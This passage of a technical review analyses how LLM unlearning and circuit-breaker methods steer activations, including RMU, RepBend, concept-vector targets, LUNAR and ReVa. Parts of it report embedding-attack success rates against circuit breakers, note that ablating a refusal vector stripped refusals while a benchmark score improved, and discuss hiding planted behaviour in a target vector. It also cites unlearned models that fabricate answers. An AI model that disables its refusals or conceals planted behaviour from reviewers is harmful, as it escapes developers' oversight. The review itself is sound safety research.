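where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The result also holds when training reduces the cosine, since this only reverses the gradient. Suppose that the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one has reached (5, 0). Gradient descent moves it straight down, for instance to (5, −1), and its length rises from 5 to 5.10. As *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) shows with Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length grows by the square of the step.

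This explains the sign of the change better than its size. The growth from a complete quarter-turn shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller, so dramatic growth needs either large steps or another cause. RR also updates weights that many activations share, so no single activation moves exactly along its own gradient.

Sondej and Yang point out that adding a large random vector also lowers the cosine, while leaving the original content in place. Adding (−40, 30) to (3, 4) gives (−37, 34). The cosine with the original drops from 1 to 0.10, but the component along the original direction is still 5 units long. This may well be easier for low-rank adapters to learn than a separate rotation for each activation, because one long vector can decouple all the harmful activations at once. If so, RR training ends up close to RMU's solution on its own.

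To close off this route, Sondej and Yang replaced the cosine with the dot product, the cosine multiplied by both lengths. In the example, the dot product is 25 both before and after the addition, so the long vector gains nothing. They apply this loss to the outputs of the MLPs before these enter the residual stream:

L_forget = ReLU(m_new · m_old) / (average norm of m_old)²

Here m_new and m_old are the new and original MLP outputs. The loss is zero on the same half-space as the cosine loss, but training has to remove the original component to reach it. In the paper's tests, the dot-product loss damaged the model much less than the cosine loss for the same amount of unlearning, and cosine-based methods tended to increase activation norms. This is the better evidence for decoupling, since it suggests that much of the increase in norm is avoidable.

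RR's success therefore doesn't count against the norm view, because direction and length changed together there too. The two views may also be closer than they appear. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* attributes the broken output to activations far outside the region the model normally uses, which can result from an unusual length, an unusual direction or both.

A cleaner test would hold the length fixed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that does this by changing the direction of activations while the model runs and then restoring their length. The paper gives two reasons for this design: direction carries more information than length, and changes in length destabilise the computations in later layers. The second reason supports the norm view when the aim is to break the model's output on hazardous text.

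### The loss as a triplet loss

*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposed RepBend, which rewards Euclidean distance from the original activation instead of a change of angle. If the original is (3, 4), moving to (30, 40) counts as 45 units of progress, although the direction is the same. RepBend also pulls the activations on harmful requests towards one another, so that the model responds to them consistently. On Llama-3-8B, attacks succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time against RepBend, compared with 8.0% against the published circuit-breaker model.

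Simko and colleagues proved that both forget losses are special cases of a triplet loss, which image-recognition researchers developed to bring similar items together and keep different ones apart. For an activation on harmful text, it is

L_forget = ReLU(d₁(h_new, p) − d₂(h_new, h_old) + m)

The functions d₁ and d₂ measure distance, p is a point to move towards, and m is the margin. Training stops pushing the activation once it is at least m farther from its original value than from p.

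RR has no destination, so d₁ is zero. With d₂ equal to 1 − cos and the margin m equal to 1, the expression becomes ReLU(0 − (1 − cos) + 1) = ReLU(cos), which is RR's loss. The expression gives RepBend's loss when d₂ is Euclidean distance, p is the average of the new harmful activations, and m is so large that the ReLU never reaches zero. RR therefore stops pushing at a right angle, while RepBend's loss can fall without limit.

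For Euclidean distance, a finite margin provides that stopping point. Simko and colleagues found that the published RepBend version of Llama-3-8B scored 49.1% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, down from 75.4%, and that some of its answers degenerated into meaningless strings. Their own variant, which combined RepBend's components with a margin, scored 73.8%. The two models also differed in other ways, and RepBend caused no such drop on Mistral-7B, so the unlimited loss probably makes training fragile without always ruining the model.

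The experiments also made the loss depend on activation length again. Simko and colleagues measured distance with a mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance and set the margin for harmful text to 1,500. Since cosine distance is never more than 2, nearly all of the margin has to come from the Euclidean part. Unless the distance is summed over many tokens, the new activations must become very long.

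They then removed parts of the loss to test which ones mattered. The version closest to circuit breaking had no target for the activations, and the embedding attack succeeded on 9 of 41 requests as judged by StrongREJECT, compared with 12 for the circuit-breaker model. Adding the pull towards the average harmful activation reduced the count to 3, and adding a further term that separates harmful from harmless activations raised it to 5. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the defence works better when the loss gives activations a target as well as pushing them away from their original values.

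## The view that the target should carry meaning

RMU chooses the direction of its target vector at random. Supporters of a third view think this wastes an opportunity. They expect a long vector that represents refusal or truthfulness to disrupt the original activation about as well as a random one, while also influencing what the model does instead of answering.

### What a random target makes a model write

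*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) gives an example of how a random target can fail. Shen and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on invented contracts between invented companies, then used several methods to make it forget one of the contracts. Asked when that contract took effect, the NPO model gave a wrong date. The RMU model, which uses a random target, wrote a number and then repeated the word "name" and quotation marks. The original Llama2-7B, which had never seen the contracts, replied that it had no specific information about this one. Shen and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should respond to questions about forgotten material as an ordinary model responds to unfamiliar questions.

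The problem is worse in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that R²MU, a version of RMU for such models, produced illegible reasoning on 95% to 100% of prompts about forgotten material.

An RMU model can also write fluent falsehoods. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du et al., ACL 2026) gives the example of an RMU model that invented a description of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its cardiovascular risks. Losing the knowledge did not make Zephyr-7B more likely to decline to answer or express uncertainty. It did so on 1.9% of the WMDP biology questions before RMU and on 1.4% afterwards.

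A target that carries meaning matters more for harmless users than for stopping attackers. Gibberish stops an attacker as well as a refusal does, but a student who asks about a related, harmless subject is worse off with an invented answer than with "I don't know".

### A concept vector as the target

Dang and colleagues start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a language model encodes a high-level concept such as truthfulness as a direction in its activations. If so, moving an activation along that direction should make the model behave more truthfully. They adopt Li and colleagues' claim that the target vector's length causes the forgetting, and reason that a long vector along a concept direction would also overwhelm the original activation, but with a signal that later layers can interpret. They therefore predict that pushing forget-set activations towards a concept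 vector makes a model forget, leaves its general knowledge intact and brings out the behaviour that matches the concept. They call this the Controllable Side Effect Hypothesis.

Finding a concept vector requires two sets of prompts that differ in the concept. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and labelled half of its question–answer pairs as true or false. They ran the original model on these pairs and recorded its activations at the layer where unlearning would happen. They then trained a logistic regression probe, which computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates and converts it into the probability that the answer is true. The weights form a vector that points from false towards true, and dividing it by its norm gives the unit concept vector λ.

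Representational Addition (RAd) shifts each forget-set activation along this vector:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − (h_old + c·λ)‖²

This is CUT's loss with the probe's vector in place of the novice direction. Representational Ablation (RAb) takes away the part of the activation that already lies along the vector:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − (h_old − c·⟨h_old, λ⟩·λ)‖²

The dot product ⟨h_old, λ⟩ gives the size of that part. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4) and λ is (1, 0). Addition with c = 10 sets the target at (13, 4), while ablation with c = 1 sets it at (0, 4). Both methods use RMU's retain loss on Wikitext. If the hypothesis holds, addition should strengthen the behaviour and ablation should weaken it.

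### Truthfulness

The table gives the results for the truth vector and for a random vector used in the same two losses. The WMDP score is the average over biology and cybersecurity. MC1 is the version of TruthfulQA in which the model chooses the one true answer from several options.

| | Zephyr-7B: WMDP | MMLU | MC1 | Mistral-7B: WMDP | MMLU | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 39.0% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 28.2% |
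| Add random vector | 25.6% | 55.9% | 38.4% | 25.5% | 53.6% | 28.6% |
| Add truth vector | 28.2% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 25.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |
| Ablate random vector | 50.2% | 57.7% | 38.6% | 51.1% | 58.7% | 28.4% |
| Ablate truth vector | 32.9% | 52.0% | 26.1% | 29.7% | 50.2% | 24.1% |

Adding either vector brings WMDP close to chance, so the truth vector's meaning did not improve the forgetting. But the truth vector raised MC1, a separate test of 817 questions, by 5.9 points on both models, or about 48 more correct answers. The random vector changed MC1 by 0.6 points or less.

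Some of the gain on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA may come from questions the probe had already seen, since that version asks the same questions as the one that supplied the probe's training data. This cannot explain all of the improvement, because Dang and colleagues scored the open-ended answers only on the half of the data they had kept back from the probe. On Zephyr-7B, word overlap with the reference answers rose by 8.4 points with the truth vector and 2.2 points with the random one. On Mistral-7B, the gains were 15.4 and 1.2 points.

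Ablating the truth direction is a worse method of unlearning than adding it. In Zephyr-7B, ablation left a higher WMDP score and lowered the MMLU score more. Dang and colleagues say they designed both losses to test the hypothesis, not to compete with existing methods.

### Why removing a random direction does so little

Addition moves every activation by a distance of c, whatever the direction. Ablation at c = 1 removes only the activation's existing component along the direction. For a random direction, this component is typically very small, because the direction is nearly orthogonal to the activation. With 4,096 coordinates, it is about 1/64 of the activation's length, or 0.08 for an activation of length 5. Removing it leaves an activation whose cosine with the original is 0.9999, so the later layers can use it as before. Adding a random vector of length 6.5 at right angles turns the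 same activation by 52 degrees.

Activations may have a large component along a concept direction, unlike a random one. For example, many kinds of text can carry a signal about whether a statement is true, and removing that signal changes the activation noticeably. Dang and colleagues focus on content, saying that ablating a random direction removes something unrelated to any concept. The difference in the size of the component removed may explain the result just as well.

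Their own sentiment experiments complicate this account. Ablating a random direction in those experiments lowered WMDP to 37.7% on Zephyr-7B and 44.2% on Mistral-7B, which is hard to explain if the ablation removed only a sixty-fourth of each activation. A larger coefficient could explain the drop. At c = 100, the component of 0.08 becomes a displacement of 8, so the loss pushes the activation far past zero along the random direction instead of removing that direction.

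### Sentiment, refusal and instructions

For sentiment, the probe learned to separate negative film reviews from positive ones. After unlearning with the negative-to-positive vector, Zephyr-7B called 43.9% of negative reviews negative, down from 82.5%, and 44.9% of them positive, up from 13.3%. Using a random vector instead changed these figures much less, to 77.1% and 16.8%. WMDP accuracy fell to about 26% with either vector.

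Dang and colleagues also interpret the ablation results as a shift towards one sentiment or the other, but this reading fails because the two ablations they report are the same operation. They ablate the positive-to-negative vector for the test on negative reviews and the negative-to-positive vector for the test on positive reviews. Reversing λ also reverses the sign of the dot product, so the two minus signs cancel. Accordingly, Zephyr-7B has identical WMDP and MMLU scores in both tests. The ablated model correctly labels 44.2% of negative reviews and 66.6% of positive ones, an average of 55.4%, which is slightly better than chance. Ablation seems to have removed much of the model's ability to recognise sentiment without making it consistently positive or negative. That still fits the hypothesis, which covers capabilities as well as behaviour.

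In the refusal experiments, which had the most dramatic results, the probe separated harmful instructions from harmless ones, and Dang and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "As an AI language model".

| | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions refused: original model | 8.6% | 3.8% |
| After adding a random vector | 9.6% | 4.8% |
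| After adding the refusal vector | 37.5% | 100.0% |
| Harmful instructions refused: original model | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| After ablating a random vector | 82.7% | 98.1% |
| After ablating the refusal vector | 49.0% | 1.9% |

The Llama-3-8B model that refused every harmless instruction still scored 62.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.8% for the original. A multiple-choice test can miss such a failure because the usual scoring only compares the probabilities of the options, so the model never has to write a reply.

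A target vector can act as an instruction. Dang and colleagues gave Zephyr-7B the name of a country without saying what to do with it, and the model replied with the capital 24.6% of the time. They trained a probe to separate such prompts from prompts that asked for the capital, and used the probe's vector as the target. After unlearning with this target, the model gave the capital 69.0% of the time, compared with 11.2% for a random vector, but its scores on three unrelated tasks, such as giving antonyms, fell.

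More demanding behaviour came with larger trade-offs. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector derived from prompts with five worked examples raised accuracy on school arithmetic from 10.1% to 47.2% when the test prompt contained no examples. But WMDP accuracy fell only from 64.4% to 41.6%, and MMLU accuracy dropped by 13 points.

None of these test prompts concerned biology or cybersecurity. The training shifted activations on hazardous text, yet it also changed how the models handled film reviews and country names. The results are therefore good evidence both that the target's meaning affects behaviour and that the effect spreads well beyond the forget set.

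Random vectors have side effects too. In one run, after unlearning with a random vector, Mistral-7B gave neither of the two permitted labels for 93.2% of positive reviews. On a test of stereotypes, it chose the stereotyped option 24.2 points less often after unlearning with a vector meant to reduce bias, but also 14.0 points less often after unlearning with a random vector. Some of the apparent control may therefore be disruption, so the comparison with a random vector matters for each result.

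Dang and colleagues also added the truth vector to activations at inference time, without any training. This raised TruthfulQA scores, but WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The vector evidently produces the truthful behaviour by itself, but selective forgetting needs the training, because that is the only step that treats hazardous text differently from other text.

### Inability to answer as the target

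Shen and colleagues chose a target for a practical purpose, which was to make the model say that it cannot answer. Their method, LUNAR, averages the original model's activations over a set of reference prompts that it already declines to answer, and subtracts the average over the forget set:

r = mean(h_old on reference prompts) − mean(h_old on forget set)

The target for each forget-set activation is h_old + r. Suppose two forgotten questions have the activations (2, 4) and (4, 4), with a mean of (3, 4), and the reference prompts have a mean of (8, −6). Then r is (5, −10), and the targets are (7, −6) and (9, −6). The mean of the targets matches the mean of the reference prompts, but the difference between the two questions' activations stays the same. This may be why LUNAR's refusals can mention the particular contract or person in the question, which would be impossible if every question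 had the same activation.

The reference prompts need not resemble the forgotten material. Shen and colleagues used either harmful requests, which trigger a model's safety training, or 200 questions about things that do not exist, such as the laws of imaginary countries. Both kinds of prompt worked about equally well for removing individual facts from three models. Training changes only the matrix that writes the MLP's output into the residual stream at the chosen layer.

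On the invented contracts, LUNAR's replies contained 0.7% of the words in the correct answers about the forgotten contract and 92% of those about the others. For DPO, which trains the model to prefer replies like "I don't know" to the original answers, the figures were 20% and 89%. Shen and colleagues also measured how closely the replies resembled a list of well-phrased statements of ignorance. LUNAR scored 0.68 and DPO 0.52. This comparison is somewhat biased towards LUNAR, because its developers chose the layer partly by how closely the replies resembled such a list.

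For comparison, Shen and colleagues retrained a model without the forgotten contract. It scored only 0.36 on the same measure, and its replies shared 34% of the words in the correct answers, presumably because it kept guessing dates and names in the usual format. LUNAR behaves quite differently from this retrained model, but Shen and colleagues consider the original chat model, which admits ignorance, the better standard. This seems reasonable for hazardous knowledge, since the developer cares more about what the model reveals than about reproducing a model that nobody can build. But the paper's tests cover invented contracts, invented authors and individual facts, so they provide little evidence about removing a whole field such as virology.

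### A refusal vector after RMU

Gu and colleagues applied a similar idea to WMDP in a method called ReVa. They first unlearned Zephyr-7B with RMU, then gave the unlearned model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons are in a particular private person's brain, with instructions to admit uncertainty. They averaged the activations at the last token before each reply to get a refusal vector r. In a second round of training, they used RMU's forget loss with c·r as the target. They set c to 0.8 and got the best results at layer 18 of 32.

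After ReVa, the model declined 60.9% of the biology questions, up from 1.4% after RMU alone. Its accuracy was 30.6% on WMDP biology and 57.6% on MMLU, about the same as after RMU. Gu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the RMU model to write "I don't know", which produced slightly more refusals, 63.4%. But when asked whether it was really sure that it did not know, the fine-tuned model kept to its refusal in about 41% of cases, compared with about 75% for the ReVa model. ReVa took about six minutes on two GPUs, while the fine-tuning took 130 minutes on eight.

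With ReVa, the share of questions the model declined fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of rephrasing. Gu and colleagues present the method as a way to be honest with ordinary users, not as a defence against a determined attacker.

The most informative result for the choice of target came from training the original model directly towards the refusal vector, without RMU. WMDP biology accuracy stayed at 64.7% and the model declined only 2.4% of the questions, so a meaningful target was not enough to produce either forgetting or refusal.

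This seems to conflict with Dang and colleagues' experiment, where a refusal vector lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP score to 26.7%. But the targets were very different. Theirs added a scaled concept direction to each activation. ReVa's vector is an average of ordinary activations, and if it keeps its natural length, multiplying it by 0.8 gives a target slightly shorter than a typical activation. On that reading, both experiments are consistent with the norm view about forgetting, and the target's meaning affects only what the model does once it can no longer access the knowledge. The vectors also came from different kinds of prompts, so the comparison is not conclusive.

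Some evidence suggests that a meaningful target also helps with forgetting. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) compares another concept, random Gaussian noise and a vector optimised to produce a rejection as targets for the activation of a forgotten concept. All three worked well, though noise did slightly worse. The suggested reason is that the other two give the model something else to output, which further suppresses the original answer. Dang and colleagues' WMDP scores show no consistent advantage for meaningful targets.

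### Weighting the coordinates

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* introduces SRMU, a method that measures which coordinates of the activation are more active on hazardous text than on ordinary text and moves those the furthest. The meaning is in how far each coordinate moves, since SRMU does not look for a direction that represents a concept.

The method computes the average activation of each coordinate on the forget set, v_f, and on the retain set, v_r. The best-performing version of the importance score is

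I = log(1 + v_f / v_r)

with a tiny constant added to v_r to avoid division by zero. SRMU divides all the scores by the largest one, so that they run up to 1. It then draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each coordinate and uses the target c·(sign × score). Suppose the first coordinate averages 2 on hazardous text and 1 on ordinary text, while the second averages 1 on both. The scores are log 3 and log 2, or 1 and 0.63 after rescaling. With c = 10 and the signs + and −, the target is (10, −6.3).

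On Zephyr-7B, the gain over RMU is small when Wikitext is the retain set. It is clearer when the retain set comes from the same field as the forget set and shares much of its vocabulary.

| | Wikitext: WMDP | MMLU | Same field: WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 58.5% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 28.4% | 56.9% | 44.8% | 51.9% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.0% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 51.2% |
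| SRMU | 27.2% | 57.1% | 37.7% | 52.5% |

With the overlapping retain set, SRMU removed 57% of the WMDP score above chance and RMU removed 33%, at similar MMLU scores. SRMU works better in this setting but still leaves much of the knowledge in place.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* attributes its results to both the importance scores and the vector of signs. Its ablations with Wikitext support the scores much more than the signs. MMLU fell to 51.7% without the scores. Replacing the signs with random numbers between 0 and 1, as in RMU, made little difference, with WMDP at 27.6% and MMLU at 56.7%. The signs are random, so they carry no meaning of their own.

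One of these ablations shows that direction can matter at a given length. When every sign was +1, MMLU collapsed to 28.8%. That target is exactly as long as one with mixed signs, provided the scores and c are the same, so length alone cannot explain the damage. A direction with only positive coordinates is not a sufficient explanation either. The vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 also has only positive coordinates, and its cosine with the all-positive vector is about 0.87, but it is only about 58% as long. The damage seems to have come from length and direction together.

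### Whether a chosen target could plant unwanted behaviour

Dang and colleagues warn that someone could misuse their method by choosing a target that makes a model less truthful or weakens its safety training. Their refusal experiment comes close to such misuse. After they ablated the refusal vector, Llama-3-8B complied with nearly all harmful instructions, yet its WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 38.4%, which would count as an improvement in safety on that benchmark alone.

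This gives an attacker little new power, because anyone who can run the method has the model's weights and can train the refusals away directly. Concealment is a more serious concern. In ordinary fine-tuning, the training data usually contain examples of the behaviour that the developer wants, and a reviewer can read them. Here the data are scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, and the behaviour depends on a list of 4,096 numbers. A developer could also cause harm accidentally by choosing a refusal vector for good reasons and releasing a model that refuses far too much.

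Dang and colleagues recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the target concept, and have them reviewed before release. This would help with accidents, but a dishonest developer could mislabel the vector. A reviewer would therefore also need to test the finished model's behaviour on ordinary and harmful requests, or compare the vector with known concept directions. The same tests make sense for a random target, since the Mistral-7B model trained with one stopped labelling reviews.

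## How the form, length and layer of the target are chosen

After picking a direction for the target, random or meaningful, a developer still has to decide whether to send every hazardous text to the same point, how long the target should be, and at which layer to apply it. Much of the theory and most of the experiments on these choices come from Dang and colleagues' *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*. The paper also introduces Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length in proportion to the model's activations.

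### Absolute and additive targets

RMU's target is the same point for every token (an absolute target), while CUT's is each token's original activation plus a fixed shift (an additive target). Suppose two hazardous texts have the activations (3, 4) and (5, 2). With the absolute target (20, 0), both end up at (20, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. With the additive shift (20, 0), they end up at (23, 4) and (25, 2). The difference between them is still (2, −2), and anyone who knew the shift could subtract it to recover the originals.

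Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, used a random shift instead of CUT's novice direction and called the method Random Steering Vector (RSV):

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − (h_old + c·u)‖²

Here u is again a random vector of length 1, but its coordinates come from a normal distribution, so it is equally likely to point in any direction, unlike RMU's vector. The shift must stay fixed throughout training for the same reason as RMU's target.

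The additive form does not seem to weaken the forgetting. The random vector in the truthfulness experiments was also an additive target, and it brought WMDP accuracy close to chance. Training can therefore lower the benchmark score without erasing what distinguishes one hazardous text from another. The two forms also preserve general ability about equally well. Dang and colleagues found that the RMU and RSV versions of Zephyr-7B each scored within 1.7 points of the original on eight tests of areas such as common sense and school science.

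The same paper gives a mathematical reason why a random shift v should make a model worse on the forget set. For a small shift, the model's loss on a hazardous text changes by about

v·s + ½ vᵀHv

where s is the slope of the loss and H is its curvature. Over many random shifts, the slope term averages zero, because opposite shifts cancel. The curvature term remains, and it is positive if the loss curves upwards. For example, let the loss be h², with h = 1. Shifts of +1 and −1 give losses of 4 and 0, whose average of 2 is higher than the original loss of 1.

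A model unlearned with RSV has only one shift, however, and in this example a fixed shift of −1 would improve it. In thousands of dimensions, a random shift is nearly orthogonal to the slope, so the conclusion probably holds for most draws. But the argument also relies on the shift being small, and the shifts that produce forgetting are usually large.

A target can also be a distribution instead of a point. Representation Noising, which Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains the activations on harmful text to match random noise. This constrains the activations as a group but does not determine where each one goes. If the activations on different texts were already distributed exactly like the noise, the matching loss would be zero and every text would keep its own activation. Activations can therefore match the noise and still carry information about the text.

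### Three ways to set the length

The simplest choice is a fixed coefficient, such as RMU's c = 6.5 for Zephyr-7B. If the original activation has a norm of 20 and is at right angles to the random direction u, it must shrink to about a third of its length to reach the target. The squared distance to the target starts at 20² + 6.5² ≈ 442, and shrinking the activation to zero reduces it to about 42. Removing the original activation therefore eliminates about 90% of the initial forget loss, and moving from zero to the target eliminates the remaining 10%. Because this target is shorter than the original activation, the idea that an abnormally long activation overwhelms the later layers cannot apply to it.

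Adaptive RMU multiplies the original norm by a factor β:

L_forget = average of ‖h_new − β·‖h_old‖·u‖²

With β = 5, the target for the same activation has a norm of 100. The direction u is still the same for every input, so the target depends on the original activation only through its norm. For example, activations with norms of 4 and 6 have the targets 20u and 30u.

The table compares these targets with an additive one for an activation of norm 20 at right angles to u. The halfway column matters because the retain loss can stop training before the activation reaches its target.

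| Target | Length of the target | Squared distance at the start | Angle to the original, halfway | Angle to the original, at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, c = 6.5 | 6.5 | 442 | 18° | 90° |
| Additive, c = 6.5 | 21.0 | 42 | 9° | 18° |
| Adaptive, β = 5 | 100 | 10,400 | 79° | 90° |

An additive shift of 6.5 barely changes this activation even when training succeeds completely, so the coefficient of an additive target also has to suit the usual activation norm.

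A loss can also ignore length by dividing the activation by its own norm before comparing it with u:

‖h_new/‖h_new‖ − u‖² = 2 − 2cos(h_new, u)

This loss is 2 when the activation is at right angles to u and 0 when it points along u, whatever its length, so there is no coefficient to choose. It would help separate the effects of direction and length in an experiment, although gradient descent would still tend to lengthen the activation, as it does with Representation Rerouting.

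### Why a constant activation should give wrong answers

Dang and colleagues try to derive RMU's effect on the model's answers from its effect on the activations. They assume that training succeeds, so that the activation of every token in a hazardous text is

h_new = c·u + ε

where ε is a small random error from a normal distribution, with variance η in each coordinate. Let g stand for everything the model computes after layer ℓ, up to the logits, which are the scores it gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. For a small error,

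logits = g(c·u + ε) ≈ g(c·u) + J·ε

The Jacobian matrix J gives the change in each logit for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. The logits therefore have a normal distribution with mean g(c·u) and covariance η·JJᵀ. For example, if a token's logit depends on only one coordinate and changes three times as much as that coordinate, its variance is 9η. Dang and colleagues conclude that the logits are random, that the model is therefore less confident, and that it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

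The assumption implies the wrong answers but not the low confidence. With no error, the logits would be g(c·u) for every hazardous question, so the answer could not depend on the question, and accuracy would fall to about chance. But g(c·u) might strongly favour one token. If three tokens had logits of 12, 1 and 1, the first would have a probability above 99.9%, and the model would give the same answer to every hazardous question with high confidence.

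Dang and colleagues also argue that a larger c could make the logits more random, because the coordinates of u are random and the variance of c·u is c² times the variance of u. But RMU draws u once, before training, so this variance describes how much the target would differ between training runs with different draws. Within one unlearned model, c·u is constant, and only the error ε can make the logits differ between prompts.

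A larger c probably makes that error matter less. Later layers rescale their input, so the error's effect depends on its size relative to the length of the activation. An error of length 1 at right angles to a vector of length 6.5 turns it by about 9 degrees, but the same error turns a vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. A longer target should therefore make the logits more alike across prompts, unless the error grows with c.

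The derivation also makes a smaller error by treating the coordinates of c·u as random numbers between 0 and c, which ignores the division that gives u a length of 1. At c = 6.5, the coordinates would average 3.25, far more than they do in Zephyr-7B. The variance is still proportional to c², so this error changes the numbers but not the argument.

The assumption may also fail. In *Understanding the Effects of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning*, a master's thesis based partly on the same work, Dang (2025) adds that the experiments took the activations from the MLP module. If these are the MLP's outputs, the model adds them to a residual stream that still carries the earlier content. An absolute target for the MLP's output then acts as an additive target for the residual stream, and later layers can still receive information about the question.

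Two sample answers in the thesis suggest that the RMU model's activations still carried some information about the prompt. One question described a laboratory set-up and asked which microorganism a colleague might be growing. The RMU model picked the right option and wrote out the bacterium's name. It also copied out the right option for a question about a JavaScript engine. Two correct choices could be luck, but a model whose activations were the same for every prompt could not copy text from the prompt. The Adaptive RMU model answered both questions with gibberish.

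### Measuring the loss of confidence

Dang and colleagues tested the prediction that RMU models generate tokens with low confidence, using 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP. They compared the original Zephyr-7B with RMU versions trained at c = 1, 2, 5 and 10. Each model wrote 30 tokens per question, always choosing the most likely next token, and they recorded the logit of each chosen token. The unlearned models' logits were generally lower and more tightly clustered than the original's.

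The lower values are consistent with the prediction. The tighter clustering fits a nearly constant activation better than random logits. The highest logit is also only a rough measure of confidence, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. With only two tokens, logits of 12 and 11 give the first token a probability of 73%, while logits of 5 and 0 give it 99%.

Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, deliberately reduce a model's confidence to train a probe that estimates, from a model's activations, how likely its answer is to be correct. The probe needs examples of uncertainty, which are hard to find if the model answers nearly all the available questions correctly. They therefore make an altered copy that is uncertain about easy questions, train the probe on the copy, and then use the probe on the original model. This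 works only if the artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty in the activations.

A comparison on Llama-3.2-3B with 400 questions included RMU as one way to alter the copy. The calibration error is the gap between the probe's estimates and the model's actual accuracy. The ranking score is the probability that the probe rates a correct answer above an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.

| How the copy was altered | Calibration error | Ranking score |
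|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 0.230 | 0.687 |
| RMU | 0.172 | 0.679 |
| NPO | 0.266 | 0.611 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.077 | 0.748 |

RMU reduced the calibration error by a quarter but did not help the probe tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Hager and colleagues chose gradient ascent for their main unlearning experiments. RMU evidently creates some useful uncertainty, but activations near a random target may not look much like those of a model that is naturally unsure.

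Hager and colleagues' experiments with dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's values to zero, suggest the same thing. Beyond a certain amount of dropout, the probes worked less well on the original model, and the copy's activations had moved further from the originals. RMU can move activations a long way, but they report only one RMU configuration, so better settings might narrow the gap.

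### The argument from noise sensitivity

To find the best value of c, Dang and colleagues treat unlearning as adding noise to an activation. They define the noise sensitivity of the layers after ℓ as the relative change in their output when their input changes by a vector ξ:

Φ = ‖g(h + ξ) − g(h)‖² / ‖g(h)‖²

If an output of length 10 moves by 2, Φ is 4/100, or 0.04. Here h is the average activation on the forget set. RMU replaces it with c·u + ε, which is the same as adding the noise ξ = c·u + ε − h. Dang and colleagues then describe unlearning as making Φ as small as possible. They replace g with its linear approximation J, set the derivative with respect to c to zero, and get

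c = cos(Ju, J(h − ε)) · ‖J(h − ε)‖ / ‖Ju‖

The algebra is correct, but the objective seems to be reversed. A small Φ means the later layers produce almost the same output as before, whereas unlearning is meant to change that output. RMU's forget loss also does not contain Φ, and it pulls the activation towards c·u regardless of the effect on the output.

The problem is that the formula gives the target that disturbs the model least. For example, if J leaves vectors unchanged and the error is zero, the formula reduces to c = u·h. For h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), c is 3, so the target is (3, 0), the point along u closest to the original activation. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions and an activation of norm 20, c typically has a magnitude of about 0.3.

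When Dang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B at layer 7, the activations aligned more closely with u as c increased, and at c = 5 and c = 10 most of their cosines with u were close to 1. Dang and colleagues also take the formula to mean that a larger c has this effect, but the formula doesn't show that, because it relates c to the original activation, which stays the same when a developer chooses a larger c. Geometry is enough to explain the result, since a longer target turns an activation further even when training covers only part of the distance.

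A measurement in the same paper is more useful for choosing c. Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average forget-set activation in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that deeper layers were less sensitive to it. They infer that c needs to be larger at deeper layers. The preprint also has "larger c" for early layers, but this is a misprint, and the AAAI conference version has "smaller c".

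The sensitivity may be lower simply because activations are longer at deeper layers, so the same noise is smaller relative to them. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, sensitivity was lowest at layer 8, just after the layer where RMU lengthened the activations. This fits that explanation and is hard to reconcile with the claim that a larger c makes the output more random.

### Why a fixed length fails at deeper layers

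Dang and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, with c fixed at 6.5. It was effective only at layers 3 to 10. At those layers, the norms of the activations on hazardous text started below 6.5 and grew towards that value during training. At the later layers, the norms started above 6.5 and stayed the same, and the forget loss did not converge. Dang and colleagues conclude that c has to be larger than the norm of the activations.

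The pattern is clear but needs further explanation, because a squared loss can shorten an activation as well as lengthen it. The retain loss is a likely obstacle, because it multiplies the squared drift on ordinary text by 1,200, and longer activations probably drift further. Suppose an activation on ordinary text drifts by 1% of its length. This adds 0.05² × 1,200 = 3 to the loss at norm 5 and 48 at norm 20. If the activations on hazardous text have the same norms and are at right angles to u, the initial forget loss is 67 at norm 5 and 442 at norm 20. The forget loss is therefore 22 times the retain loss at norm 5, but only 9 times at norm 20.

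With Adaptive RMU and β = 5, the forget loss in this example is 217 times the penalty for the drift at both norms, because both terms grow with the square of the norm. The same retain weight therefore has about the same effect at every layer, which may matter as much as the longer target does.

### What Adaptive RMU gains

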